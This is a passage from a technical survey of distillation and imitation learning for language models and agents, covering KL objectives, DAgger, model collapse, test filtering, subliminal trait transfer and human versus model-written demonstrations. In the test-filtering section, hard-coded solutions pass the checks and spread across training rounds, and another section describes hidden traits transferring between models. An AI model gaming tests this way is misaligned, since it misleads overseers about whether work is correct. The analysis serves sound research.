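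Suppose the teacher makes each of two good repairs with probability 0.495 and a bad one with probability 0.01. One student assigns probability 1/3 to each of the three repairs. Another assigns 0.98 to one good repair and 0.01 to each of the others. Forward KL is 0.36 for the first student and 1.59 for the second, so it favours the student that spreads its probability evenly. Reverse KL is 0.91 for the first and 0.63 for the second, so it favours the student that concentrates on one good repair.

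*Extremely Sparse Supervision Incentivizes Reasoning Ability* (2026) describes SFT as forward KL with one sampled token in place of the sum over the vocabulary. Forward KL differs from Hinton and colleagues' soft-target loss only by the teacher's entropy, which training the student doesn't change. The SFT loss on a token sampled from the teacher is an unbiased estimate of that soft-target loss.

Researchers usually pair forward KL with teacher-written text and reverse KL with student-written text, which makes it hard to tell which choice matters. Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, tested all four combinations, with 8-billion-parameter Llama teachers and 1-billion-parameter students on medical, scientific and arithmetic questions. The best average accuracy was 72 percent for training on student-written text and 73 percent for training on teacher-written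 text. With forward KL, accuracy stayed between 71 and 73 percent in every setting, but with reverse KL it ranged from 35 to 72. The learning rate largely determined how much the students forgot. At the lower rate, scores on other benchmarks moved by at most 1.3 points, and at the higher rate they fell by 11 to 14. Training on student-written text consistently helped on harder versions of the arithmetic task. The students gave single answers, without tools or files that an early error could affect, so the results are weak evidence about long agent tasks.

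The choice between forward and reverse KL also matters when several teachers supervise one student. *Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation* (Di, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that the student minimising average forward KL is a weighted average of its teachers' distributions. Under reverse KL it is a geometric mean, rescaled to add up to 1. If one expert gives the correct answer a probability of 0.999 and three uninformed teachers give it 0.5, the ordinary average is 0.62 and the geometric one is 0.85, so reverse KL keeps more of the expert's knowledge. But if the expert gives it 0.9 and a single misleading teacher gives it one in a million, the ordinary average is 0.45 and the geometric one is 0.003. Under reverse KL, one teacher that all but rules out the right answer can therefore make the student do the same, which may be one reason on-policy distillation is sometimes fragile.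 Developers who send each prompt to only one specialist, as Reflection AI does, largely avoid this problem.

### Tests on coding agents

Coding agents are a natural test of the compounding argument because a repair can take dozens of turns. In *Imitation Learning for Multi-Turn LM Agents via On-Policy Expert Corrections*, Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured how far students trained on Claude 3.7 Sonnet's trajectories drifted from their teacher. They ran the students and the teacher 50 times each on ten repair tasks and represented the content of each history as a list of numbers. The distance between the students' histories and the teacher's dipped until about turn 10, rose sharply until turn 30, then kept rising more slowly.

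The proposed remedy, *on-policy expert corrections*, has the student start a task and the expert take over at a random turn between 0 and 30. The expert isn't told that another model wrote the earlier turns. If the final repair passes the tests, the student trains only on the expert's turns. Unlike DAgger, which collects isolated labels, this method has the expert continue to the end of the task, so tests can check the result. But it loses DAgger's guarantee, because the states after the handover result from the expert's actions rather than the student's.

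A 32-billion-parameter student initially scored 31.2 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues. Training on 3,000 complete expert trajectories raised its score to 36.0 percent, and training on a mixture of 2,000 complete trajectories and 961 corrections raised it to 40.0 percent. The difference between the two training sets is 20 issues, small enough that repeated training runs would be needed to establish its size. Two details mattered nearly as much as the method. Counting the student's own turns in the loss gave a score of only 31.8 percent, and keeping trajectories that had passed their tests but contained long repetitive loops gave 36.4 percent.

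Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, stayed closer to the original algorithm. At every turn a weighted coin decides whether teacher or student acts, and the teacher's share falls as training proceeds. Whoever acts, the teacher also writes what it would have done, and the student trains on that. The method needs only the teacher's text, so it can work with a closed model that hides its probabilities. They trained two Qwen3 students with a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 teacher and tested them on the 466 SWE-bench Verified issues that ran on their system:

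| Training method | 4-billion student (percent solved) | 8-billion student (percent solved) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2 | 7.7 |
| RL | 11.6 | 8.2 |
| SFT on successful teacher trajectories | 22.9 | 23.4 |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4 | 26.2 |
| Student starts, teacher finishes | 24.5 | 27.3 |
| DAgger, turn by turn | 27.3 | 29.8 |

RL used only 293 tasks, against 2,338 for the other methods, so its row is not a fair comparison. The other results fit the theory. Li and colleagues also measured reverse KL between student and teacher on histories the smaller student had generated. Under SFT it fell from about 0.27 to 0.10, then rose to 0.126 with further training, while under DAgger it stayed near 0.10. On-policy distillation improved slowly at first, because a weak student's early attempts led to unproductive states where the teacher's advice helped little.

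Even so, SFT alone supplied more than 70 percent of the improvement that DAgger achieved. Compounding errors do occur in these agents, but correcting them accounts for the smaller part of the student's potential gain from its teacher. Neither paper varied task length while holding difficulty fixed, so their results don't show whether the damage grows linearly or quadratically with length.

### Repeated training on model outputs

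When each model is trained on the previous model's outputs, small errors can accumulate over the generations, which researchers call *model collapse*. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) lists three sources of error: each generation trains on a finite sample, the model may be unable to represent the data, and training may not produce the best available model. Finite sampling is enough to cause collapse by itself, as an example with a bell curve shows.

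Start with a normal (Gaussian) distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. Draw $n$ samples, fit a new normal distribution to them, draw $n$ samples from that one, and repeat. The maximum-likelihood fit uses the sample mean $\bar{x}$ and the average squared distance from it. For any sample,

$$\sum_i (x_i-\mu)^2 = \sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2 + n(\bar{x}-\mu)^2.$$

The left side has an expected value of $n\sigma^2$. The last term has an expected value of $\sigma^2$, because the mean of $n$ samples has variance $\sigma^2/n$. That leaves $(n-1)\sigma^2$ for the middle term, and dividing by $n$ gives an expected new variance of

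$$\left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)\sigma^2.$$

The sample mean sits closer to the samples than the true mean does, so the fitted curve is, on average, slightly too narrow. With $n = 100$, the expected variance after 100 rounds is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37 percent, of the original. A typical run keeps only about 13 percent, because a few runs that keep much more raise the average. Dividing by $n-1$ instead of $n$ when estimating the variance stops the average from shrinking, but the variance in a typical run still shrinks.

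The same factor applies to a choice among distinct options, such as ways of solving a problem. If each generation copies the frequencies in $n$ samples from the last, the expected chance that two random outputs differ is multiplied by $1 - 1/n$ each generation. An approach that appears in 1 percent of solutions has a 37 percent chance of being absent from a sample of 100, and once absent, it never returns. In Xie and Hu's analysis of a loop without real data, all the probability eventually settles on a single outcome.

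For one round of distillation, this loss is tiny. With the 40,820 trajectories that the *Marathoner* project kept, $1/n$ is about 0.002 percent. Developers often deliberately narrow the distribution far more by sampling at a temperature below 1, which favours likely outputs. For a bell curve, a temperature of 0.8 multiplies the variance by 0.8 each round, however many samples there are, so ten rounds leave about 11 percent of the original variance.

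These calculations assume that each generation's data replace the previous generation's. *AI Models Collapse When Trained on Recursively Generated Data* (Shumailov et al., 2024) studied such loops and found that rare events vanish first. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser et al., 2024) proved that, for linear regression, the error stays bounded if training keeps the original data and every later batch.

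Estimating a mean shows why. Keep the variance fixed and let each round add $n$ samples centred on the current estimate. If new data replace old, every round adds a fresh error with variance $\sigma^2/n$, and after $k$ rounds the estimate's variance is $k\sigma^2/n$. If the data accumulate, batch $k$ is only one part in $k$ of the pool, so it moves the estimate by only $1/k$ of its own error. The variance becomes

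$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left(1+\frac{1}{4}+\frac{1}{9}+\dots+\frac{1}{k^2}\right) < \frac{\pi^2}{6}\cdot\frac{\sigma^2}{n} \approx 1.64\,\frac{\sigma^2}{n}.$$

After 100 rounds, replacing the data each round has multiplied the variance by 100, while accumulating it has multiplied the variance by less than 1.64. By then the original data make up only 1 percent of the accumulated pool, but the early batches are still in it and keep the estimate from drifting far. The drawback is that the training set grows every round. Xie and Hu's summary that collapse becomes inevitable on purely synthetic data therefore applies to replacing the data each round, which few developers need to do.

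### What an outside check adds

A model that trains on its own unfiltered samples receives no new information about which of them are correct. A test suite or proof checker supplies some. Suppose a share $c$ of the teacher's attempts are correct, and the check passes correct attempts with probability $a$ and wrong ones with probability $b$. Among the attempts it keeps, the odds of being correct are

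$$\frac{c}{1-c}\cdot\frac{a}{b}.$$

Suppose 25 percent of attempts are correct, and the check keeps 90 percent of the correct attempts ($a = 0.9$) and 10 percent of the incorrect ones ($b = 0.1$). Then 75 percent of the kept attempts are correct. If the student reproduces that mixture and the developer repeats the process, the share rises to 96 percent. When $a = b$, filtering doesn't change the share. A model that judges its own work comes close to $a = b$ on any error it can't recognise, so the check needs to draw on something outside the model.

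The formula treats all wrong attempts alike, but some kinds are more likely to pass the tests than others. Suppose that of 100 attempts, 24 are correct, 75 fail, and one passes by returning hard-coded answers. Of the 25 that pass, 96 percent are correct. But the share of hard-coded answers rises from 1 to 4 percent, and further rounds with the same tests will not lower it. If the tests sometimes reject correct solutions but never hard-coded ones, the hard-coded share will keep growing. Testing also can't restore lost variety, because it can only select from solutions that the teacher still writes.

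### Teachers and students with the same starting weights

Unlike the earlier results, which depend only on the content of the teacher's output, the last one also depends on the models' weights. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues proved that when teacher and student share their starting weights, one small enough training step to imitate the teacher moves the student towards it, whatever the inputs. They wanted to explain experiments in which students acquired traits, such as a liking for owls, from data that never mentioned those traits.

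For squared error the proof takes a few lines. Both models start with weights $\theta_0$. The teacher then changes its weights by a small amount $\delta$, perhaps by training on a trait. Let $J$ be the matrix that converts a small change in the weights into the resulting change in the output for some input $x$. The teacher's output has then changed by about $J\delta$. The student, still at $\theta_0$, trains to reduce

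$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert f(x;\theta) - f(x;\theta_0+\delta)\rVert^2,$$

where $f$ is the model's output. The gradient of this loss at $\theta_0$ is about $-J^\top J\delta$, so a step of gradient descent with learning rate $\alpha$ changes the student's weights by $\alpha J^\top J\delta$. To compare the two changes, multiply them weight by weight and add up the products. This inner product is positive when the changes point broadly the same way:

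$$\delta^\top(\alpha J^\top J\delta) = \alpha\,\lVert J\delta\rVert^2 \ge 0.$$

A squared length cannot be negative, so the student's step cannot oppose the teacher's. If the teacher's step was a gradient step on some loss, then to a first approximation the student's step cannot raise that loss either. The argument holds whatever $x$ is about.

For example, suppose a model with two weights outputs $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, and the teacher raises $w_1$ by one small unit and $w_2$ by two. On the input $(1, -1)$, the teacher's output falls by one unit. To match that, the student lowers $w_1$ and raises $w_2$ by equal amounts. This moves $w_1$ the wrong way, but the inner product of the teacher's and student's weight changes is $(1)(-1) + (2)(1) = 1$ times the learning rate, so on balance the student has moved towards the teacher. On the input $(2, -1)$, the teacher's output has not changed and the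 student learns nothing, so the strict guarantee is only that the student does not move away from the teacher.

A similar argument works for KL divergence. With sampled text the result holds on average, and any one sample may push the other way.

The proof does not carry over to long training, for several reasons. After the first step the student has new weights and therefore a new $J$, and the product of two different matrices need not give a square. The approximation also ignores curvature, which matters when steps are large. Finally, most developers use optimisers that rescale the step for each weight. If the optimiser in the example took steps ten times larger for $w_1$, the inner product would be $(1)(-10) + (2)(1) = -8$, and the student would move away from the teacher.

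In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) tested whether the effect survives anyway. They gave a small digit-recognition network ten outputs for the digits and three with no meaning. They trained a teacher to recognise digits, then trained a student with the same starting weights only to match the teacher's three meaningless outputs on images of random noise. The student recognised 55 percent of real digits, compared with about 10 percent for guessing.

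On average, the imitation step was almost at right angles to the step that would improve digit recognition, but the two pointed slightly the same way on 78 percent of training steps. When Kitkana and Arora removed the shared part from each imitation step, accuracy fell to 10 percent, although the student matched the meaningless outputs just as well. A very weak alignment therefore caused the transfer in this network. This intervention requires knowing the trait in advance, and a network trained for five passes over noise images is very different from a language model.

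The proof doesn't apply when the teacher and student have different base models. If the two designs differ, the student has no weights that correspond to $\delta$. Even if the designs match, the student's imitation error includes every difference between the two bases, which may obscure the part due to $\delta$. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out transfer between such pairs, and a student can still learn a trait that the teacher's text openly shows. The specialists that Reflection AI and Motif merged share a starting point with their students, but RL has moved them much further than one small step, so experiments are needed to determine whether hidden traits pass between them.

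## Experiments comparing human-written and model-written demonstrations

Researchers can compare human-written and model-written demonstrations by training the same student model on the same problems with solutions from each source. *Shape of Thought* (Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) did this with three small models: Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-1.5B. Its main benchmark was MATH, a set of competition problems that comes with 7,500 human solutions for training. To produce the model-written solutions, the researchers had a larger model, Gemma-2-27B-IT, attempt each problem 64 times. They then picked at random one solution with the correct final answer and one with a wrong answer, where both existed. They trained separate copies of each student on the human solutions, the correct model solutions and the wrong model solutions.

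They repeated the experiment on grade-school word problems (GSM8K, 594 solutions per set) and short Python programs (MBPP, 354 per set). A "wrong" program was one that compiled but failed at least one test. The table gives each student's peak test accuracy in percent:

| Benchmark and student | Human solutions | Model solutions, wrong answers | Model solutions, correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
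| MATH, Gemma-2-2B | 17 | 19 | 23 |
| MATH, Llama-3.1-8B | 19 | 23 | 22 |
| MATH, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 56 | 53 | 52 |
| GSM8K, Gemma-2-2B | 29 | 40 | 38 |
| GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B | 39 | 59 | 58 |
| GSM8K, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 70 | 69 | 70 |
| MBPP, Gemma-2-2B | 22 | 26 | 29 |
| MBPP, Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 43 | 49 |
| MBPP, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 28 | 45 | 47 |

The human solutions helped Gemma and Llama very little on MATH. Gemma had already scored 17 percent and Llama 19 percent without any training, when the prompt included four worked examples. Qwen, the exception, started at 53 percent and gained slightly more from human solutions than from Gemma's.

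These are the best scores at any point in training, chosen on the test set, which inflates every column. Llama's average scores on MATH were much closer: 17 percent with human solutions, 15 with wrong model solutions and 18 with correct ones. The result for Gemma-2-2B is more reliable, because its mean peak scores over five runs were 16.2, 18.3 and 22.3 percent, in the same order, and each varied by less than a point between runs.

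The wrong-answer set keeps the author the same and changes only whether the final answer is right. Correctness mattered less than one would expect, partly because the final answer is a poor guide to the reasoning. One problem was to count the ways a student can choose four courses from six if English and at least one of two mathematics courses are compulsory. One Gemma solution counted the same three programmes three times and got 9, which happens to be correct. Another split the problem into the right cases but made an arithmetic slip in two of them and got 15. The researchers read ten Gemma solutions of each kind. Four of those with correct answers had faulty reasoning, and six of those with wrong answers had only minor faults.

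Correctness mattered much more on Countdown, a puzzle in which the student must combine given numbers to reach a target. The three students scored between 34 and 38 percent after training on correct solutions, and between 16 and 21 percent after training on wrong ones. There are no human solutions to Countdown for comparison.

### Rewording and damaging the solutions

Chandra and colleagues think the human data performed poorly mainly because they are further from the student's own distribution. A text is close to a student's distribution if the student gives its tokens high probabilities before training. On MATH, Gemma-2-2B began with a loss of 0.86 per token on human solutions and 0.57 on correct model-written ones, which correspond to typical token probabilities of 42 and 57 percent. SFT makes its largest updates on unlikely tokens, so much of the change from training on human text may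 be in how the student writes rather than in how it does mathematics.

To test this, they had Gemma-2-27B-IT reword the human solutions while keeping the same logical steps. Peak accuracy on MATH rose from 17 to 20 percent for Gemma-2-2B and from 30 to 37 percent for Gemma-2-9B, which had reached 34 percent after training on the larger model's own correct solutions. On MBPP, rewording the human programs added between 5 and 18 points.

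A good part of the problem with the human solutions was therefore their wording. It is less certain that rewording helped by bringing them closer to the student's own distribution. It lowered their perplexity (a measure of how unlikely the text is under the student model) by only about 3 percent, from 3.996 to 3.873. Judging by the starting losses, Gemma's own solutions had a perplexity about 25 percent lower than the human ones. It would be odd for such a small shift to recover half of the accuracy gap. Some of the gain may come from learning a consistent format, since the reworded solution in the published example ends with a stock sentence stating the final answer, which the human original lacks.

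Another test held closeness nearly fixed and damaged the mathematics. Gemma-2-27B-IT wrote deliberately absurd solutions, including one that calculates how many lemons go into four gallons of lemonade using a square root and a cube root. The researchers mixed these with correct solutions in different proportions:

| Share of absurd solutions | Gemma-2-2B's peak on MATH (percent) | Starting loss |
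|---|---|---|
| None | 23 | 0.57 |
| 25 percent | 18 | 0.55 |
| 50 percent | 14 | 0.59 |
| 75 percent | 12 | 0.58 |
| All | 8 | 0.59 |
| Human solutions, for comparison | 17 | 0.86 |

When a quarter of its training data was nonsense, the student still did about as well as when it was trained on human solutions. It did worse when half the data was nonsense, and when all of it was, it scored below the 12 percent it had reached with no training and no examples. All five model-written sets were about equally close to the student, so closeness can't explain the 15-point spread between them.

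### Detailed human reasoning on harder problems

In *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation*, Du, Kisačanin and colleagues (2025) tried to improve human demonstrations by asking volunteers who had once competed in mathematics to write out their thinking on 50 problems in great detail. They trained Qwen2.5-32B on these solutions and, separately, on solutions to the same problems by QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model. They chose model solutions that had correct answers and were around 3,000 tokens long, so that length would not explain the result. On 256 recent competition problems, Qwen2.5-32B averaged 19.3 percent after training on the model's solutions and 5.5 percent after training on the volunteers'.

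The researchers revised the human data three more times. One version added headings such as "But wait..." to mark a change of direction, and the next added simple special cases to try first. The researchers also noticed that people write up a solution after finding it, and so tend to state a conclusion before the steps that led there. None of the later versions beat the first. Having a model edit the last version raised the student's score from 4.5 percent to 7.8 percent with one prompt and 10.0 percent with another. This again shows that wording matters, but most of the gap remained.

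Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model built on the student's own base model, also wrote thousands of solutions with correct answers. Training on them gave about 12 percent, even though the text should have been close to the student's distribution, so model authorship alone was not enough. QwQ's solutions probably helped more because they included trying an approach, checking it and backing out. However, fifty examples can only bring out abilities the student nearly has, and the effect did not appear in students with 7 and 14 billion parameters.

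### Rewriting expert solutions in the student's own manner

A developer may still need the human solution if the student cannot find its own. Mendes and colleagues tried training directly on 417 human competition solutions, but this backfired, and they blame the steps and false starts that experts leave out. A reasoning model has learned through RL to work in small steps and check them, so imitating an expert's proof teaches it to state results that it should derive. In their experiment, the students that imitated most literally did best on the training problems and worse on new ones, as one would expect if they had learned the solutions without the method.

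Distribution Aligned Imitation Learning (DAIL) starts by having the student model rewrite each expert solution. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct did this with only a careful prompt, and its versions were about four times as long as the originals. In one geometry problem, the expert had assumed without comment that an angle was acute, and the rewritten version proved that it was.

Qwen3's reasoning models were harder to use. When they could see the solution, they kept mentioning it and checked their own work less. So two copies of the model wrote the text together, and only the second could see the solution. The first copy proposed each token. If the second gave that token a probability of at least 0.8, the token stayed. Otherwise, the second copy chose another. This kept more of the model's usual way of thinking while steering it towards the expert's approach.

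The rewritten solutions can still contain forced steps, such as ignoring the irrational part of a result to reach the known answer. DAIL's loss discourages these by comparing the student with two frozen copies of itself:

$$\sum_t \Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_\theta \,\|\, q_{\text{full}}) - \gamma\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_\theta \,\|\, q_{\text{results}})\Big]$$

The first copy, $q_{\text{full}}$, sees the whole expert solution. The second, $q_{\text{results}}$, sees only a list of answers and intermediate results with the reasoning removed, so it is inclined to jump from one result to the next. Training pulls the student towards the first copy and pushes it gently away from the second, with $\gamma$ set to 0.1. For a single token, the loss is lowest when

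$$p_\theta \propto \left(\frac{q_{\text{full}}}{q_{\text{results}}^{\,\gamma}}\right)^{1/(1-\gamma)}.$$

Suppose the student can either derive a result or state it without deriving it. The copy with the full solution gives deriving a probability of 0.7 and stating 0.3, and the copy with only the results gives them 0.1 and 0.9. The student's best probability for deriving the result is then about 0.77, instead of the 0.7 it would learn from the first copy alone.

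Mendes and colleagues tested the 7-billion-parameter student on three sets of competition problems. Each cell below gives the percentage it solved in one attempt, then the percentage it solved at least once in 128 attempts:

| Training | IMO-AnswerBench | BeyondAIME | AIME 2024 and 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.8 / 33.5 | 4.1 / 41.0 | 9.8 / 51.7 |
| DAIL on 417 human solutions | 6.4 / 37.8 | 4.3 / 46.0 | 8.8 / 63.3 |
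| RL on the same 417 problems | 7.7 / 32.8 | 4.2 / 40.0 | 9.0 / 53.3 |
| RL on over 40,000 problems | 7.7 / 27.8 | 4.9 / 27.0 | 12.0 / 41.7 |

DAIL widened the range of problems the student could sometimes solve, but the student's success rate on a single attempt stayed about the same or fell slightly. This wider range is useful before RL, which needs at least one success to learn from. In 128 varied attempts, the student will guess some AIME answers by luck, because they are whole numbers below 1,000. But its results also improved on BeyondAIME, where answers have no such limit.

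The contrastive penalty in the loss made a small difference. When the two copies wrote together, the student solved 44 of BeyondAIME's 100 problems at least once if it only learned from the copy with the full solution, and 46 with the penalty added. Most of the gain therefore came from the rewritten solutions. The researchers also trained Qwen3 models of 8 and 14 billion parameters on 669 Olympiad proofs by a coach of the US team. These models then matched their earlier 128-attempt scores with roughly half as many tokens.

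Another comparison isolates the expert's contribution. When the student saw only the final answer and wrote a solution to fit it, training on the results made it worse. That text was in the student's own manner, but it lacked the expert's ideas. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Learn Hard Problems During RL with Reference Guided Fine-tuning*. They gave a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model part of a human solution as a hint and had it reason from the beginning. After RL, a student trained on these solutions together with its own unaided successes finished ahead of one trained on its unaided successes alone. A student trained on the raw human solutions did much worse. (How far a model can get on its own traces is a separate matter.)

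Neither experiment proves that the ideas had to come from a person. Mendes and colleagues chose their 417 problems based on the failures of a 7-billion-parameter student, not those of the strongest models. They also trained a student on solutions by the much larger Qwen3-235B-A22B, using the same number of tokens per example. When allowed 4,096 tokens of reasoning, this student solved 55 percent of test problems at least once, compared with 49 percent for the DAIL student. At 512 tokens, the DAIL student did better, solving 18 percent compared with 15 percent. DAIL also needs a student that can follow the expert. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which is weaker at mathematics, did not improve.

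### Keeping the actions and replacing the reasoning

An agent's trajectory is easier to separate into parts than a proof, because its actions and reasoning are different pieces of text. Pesaran Zadeh, Choi and colleagues (2026) used this in *WEASEL*, a study of web-browsing agents. They kept each recorded expert action, such as a click, and had the student, Qwen3-8B, write its own reason for the action. The student then trained on its reasoning and the expert's action together.

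Without any training, Qwen3-8B completed 16.4 percent of tasks on WebArena-Lite, a benchmark of browsing tasks. After training on 10,000 randomly chosen steps, it completed 16.5 percent with the original reasoning and 18.2 percent when its own reasoning replaced the original. When the researchers chose the steps for relevance and variety, the scores were 17.0 and 21.2 percent. An automated system, not a human expert, had built the trajectories from online tutorials. One model's reasoning can therefore suit another model badly, and the gain from replacing it is evidence about how well the text suits the student model, not about human-written demonstrations.

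Human actions can also serve as a starting point for model-written ones. In *Efficient Agent Training for Computer Use*, He, Jin and Liu (2025) spent a day recording two people carrying out 312 tasks on Windows computers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote out the likely reasoning behind each human action, then suggested several reasonable alternatives to it. This produced about 27,000 training examples. The agent trained on them scored 10 percent higher than Claude, in relative terms, on the researchers' revised version of a Windows benchmark. It also beat agents trained on the human trajectories alone or on 3,120 trajectories by Claude.

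The human-only agent had far fewer training examples, so its worse performance is only weak evidence about their quality. The win over the agent trained on Claude's own trajectories is more informative. While completing tasks, people had brought the computer into useful states that Claude might not have reached on its own, and Claude could then suggest actions from those states.

### Robot demonstrations

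Robotics provides the clearest case of human demonstrations outperforming synthetic ones. In *SynthDemo-RL*, Kingetsu, Kurihara and colleagues (2026) trained the same robot-control model separately on two sets of demonstrations, each with 50 successful episodes per task. People controlled the robot in the first set. In the second, a scripted controller with access to the simulator's exact object positions did the tasks, and GPT-5.5 revised the plan after failures. The model succeeded 97.7 percent of the time when trained on human demonstrations and 56.7 percent when trained on synthetic ones.

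Every episode in both sets had passed the same success check, so the 40-point gap came from how the robot moved. The synthetic movements differed from the human ones in their statistics and in the untrained model's loss on them. The researchers produced new demonstrations that reduced these differences, but the student still did far worse than with human demonstrations, so their measures had not fully captured what made the human movements easier to learn from. After RL, the student that started from synthetic data reached 96.0 percent and the one that started from human data reached 97.4 percent, so the synthetic demonstrations were still good enough to start from.

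Results are better when the synthetic movements derive from human ones. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, describes MimicGen, a 2023 system that turned about 200 human demonstrations into more than 50,000 by changing the scenes, objects and robot arms. Training on these worked about as well as training on additional human demonstrations.

A frontier model can now also control a real arm directly. In *Bridging Frontier Reasoning and Robot Execution*, Kim, Trevithick and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra five human demonstrations of each task, together with short examples of how to correct mistakes, and collected its successful attempts. They trained one policy on 20 human and 20 generated demonstrations per task and another on 40 human ones:

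| Task | 20 human + 20 generated (percent) | 40 human (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Operate a claw machine | 90 | 90 |
| Stack cups | 60 | 55 |
| Fold a cloth | 40 | 50 |
| Close a lid | 15 | 10 |

Each policy succeeded in 41 of 80 trials. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to halve the human work, but a true difference of ten percentage points could easily go undetected in 80 trials. The experiment also did not include a policy trained on the 20 human demonstrations alone, so it does not show whether the generated demonstrations helped. The researchers say the result does not establish equivalence, and they are collecting more data to test policies trained entirely on generated demonstrations.

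### How much closeness explains

The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that closeness to the model's distribution matters more than "surface correctness". The experiments support this for solutions with an arithmetic slip or a wrong final answer, but not for solutions with worthless reasoning, such as the absurd ones.

The text closest to what a student model would write is not always the best training data. Gemma-2-2B scored 19 percent on MATH after training on its own correct solutions and 23 percent after training on the larger model's, although it had solved only 1,295 of the training problems and so had less of its own work to learn from. Closeness seems to determine how much of a demonstration's content the student can learn, but the content still has to be worth learning. On this view, authorship matters only indirectly. Another language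 model's text is usually closer to what the student would write than a textbook solution is, but a scripted robot controller's demonstrations have no such advantage over a person's.

The evidence for this explanation is limited. Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that perplexity and training loss are indirect measures of closeness, and that students larger than 9 billion parameters may behave differently. MATH, GSM8K and MBPP all date from 2021, so some models may have been pretrained on their problems or very similar ones. A student that has already learned some of the mathematics mainly needs practice in writing it out, which favours familiar wording over new ideas. The human solutions in these benchmarks are also short and were not written to train a reasoning model. The volunteers' detailed accounts were a fairer test and also produced worse results than model-written ones, but there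 were only 50.

The case for human records is stronger where no available model can supply a successful attempt to copy. Competition mathematics no longer fits that description for a developer with a strong teacher, since Reflection AI's specialist solved about 97 percent of AIME 2026. Physical tasks still fit it, because even with corrective examples GPT-6 Astra closed the lid in only five of ten attempts, and every attempt depended on people having shown it how. Mendes and colleagues propose their method for problems that defeat every model, which leave no model-written solution to distil. So far they have tested it only where a larger model could teach their student about as well as the experts did.

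## Experiments comparing different teacher models

A demonstration has to suit the student and contain something worth learning, so two teachers that solve the same problems may still produce students of different ability. To find out, Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?*, paired eleven reasoning models as teachers with five pretrained base models of 3 to 14 billion parameters as students. Each teacher wrote solutions to the same 5,000 mathematics problems, and a copy of each student trained on them by SFT. The researchers repeated this three times and averaged the results. The table shows eight of the teachers and three of the students, with average accuracy in percent on four mathematics benchmarks:

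| Teacher (billions of parameters) | Teacher's own score | Qwen3-14B student | Llama-3.1-8B student | Qwen2.5-7B student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking (30) | 92.3 | 77.2 | 26.7 | 50.0 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking (235) | 91.2 | 71.8 | 22.0 | 45.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (671) | 91.1 | 77.1 | 28.1 | 47.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b (120) | 88.3 | 66.7 | 15.2 | 40.7 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking (4) | 87.3 | 76.8 | 28.2 | 51.8 |
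| QwQ-32B (32) | 85.2 | 77.4 | 27.1 | 52.0 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus (14) | 72.7 | 54.1 | 14.5 | 35.2 |
| Magistral-Small (24) | 71.0 | 68.8 | 22.8 | 47.6 |

The choice of teacher changed the Qwen3-14B student's score by 23 points. But a teacher's size and its own score poorly predicted how much its students learned. All five students learned more from Qwen3-4B-Thinking than from Qwen3-235B-Thinking, which is from the same family and almost sixty times as large. The rank correlation between a teacher's own score and its student's averaged only 0.23, where 1 means the two orderings agree exactly and 0 means they are unrelated.

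Teachers from model families distant from the student's often did worse. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b was the second-worst teacher for every student, and the researchers suspect that unfamiliar patterns of reasoning are harder to learn. But model family at best roughly predicts how well a teacher will work. The Llama student scored 23.7 percent after training on outputs from Nemotron-Super, which NVIDIA built from a Llama model, and scored higher with DeepSeek-R1 and most of the Qwen teachers.

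### Rank and surprisal

Researchers usually judge whether a text suits a student by averaging the *surprisal* of its tokens, meaning the student's loss on each token before training. For Qwen2.5-7B, the average was 0.55 on Magistral-Small's solutions, 0.65 on Qwen3-8B's and 1.36 on gpt-oss-20b's. Qwen3-8B, whose average was in the middle, was the best teacher of the three. A student learns little from text that is already very familiar, but it also has trouble learning from text that is very unfamiliar.

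Yang, Lai and colleagues add a second quantity, a token's *rank* among everything the student might write next, with 1 for the most probable. A token can be improbable and still rank near the top if the student spreads its probability over many options. They argue that the best training text is full of such tokens, which the student seldom writes but which are among its leading alternatives. Their *rank-surprisal ratio* is

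$$\mathrm{RSR} = \frac{\sum_k \min(r_k,\,100)}{\sum_k s_k}$$

where $r_k$ is the rank of token $k$ and $s_k$ is its surprisal. A lower ratio is better. The cap of 100 prevents one bizarre token, which might rank in the tens of thousands, from swamping the sum.

Suppose three teachers each write a solution of three tokens:

| Solution | Student's probabilities | Ranks | Sum of ranks | Sum of surprisals | Ratio |
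|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 | 1, 1, 1 | 3 | 0.43 | 6.9 |
| New but within reach | 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 | 2, 2, 3 | 7 | 5.12 | 1.4 |
| Alien | 0.01, 0.001, 0.02 | 20, 90, 12 | 122 | 15.42 | 7.9 |

The familiar solution gets a poor ratio because its surprisal is close to zero. The alien one has high surprisal, but its ranks grow much faster. Its second token has about four times the surprisal of the middle solution's first token, but 45 times the rank.

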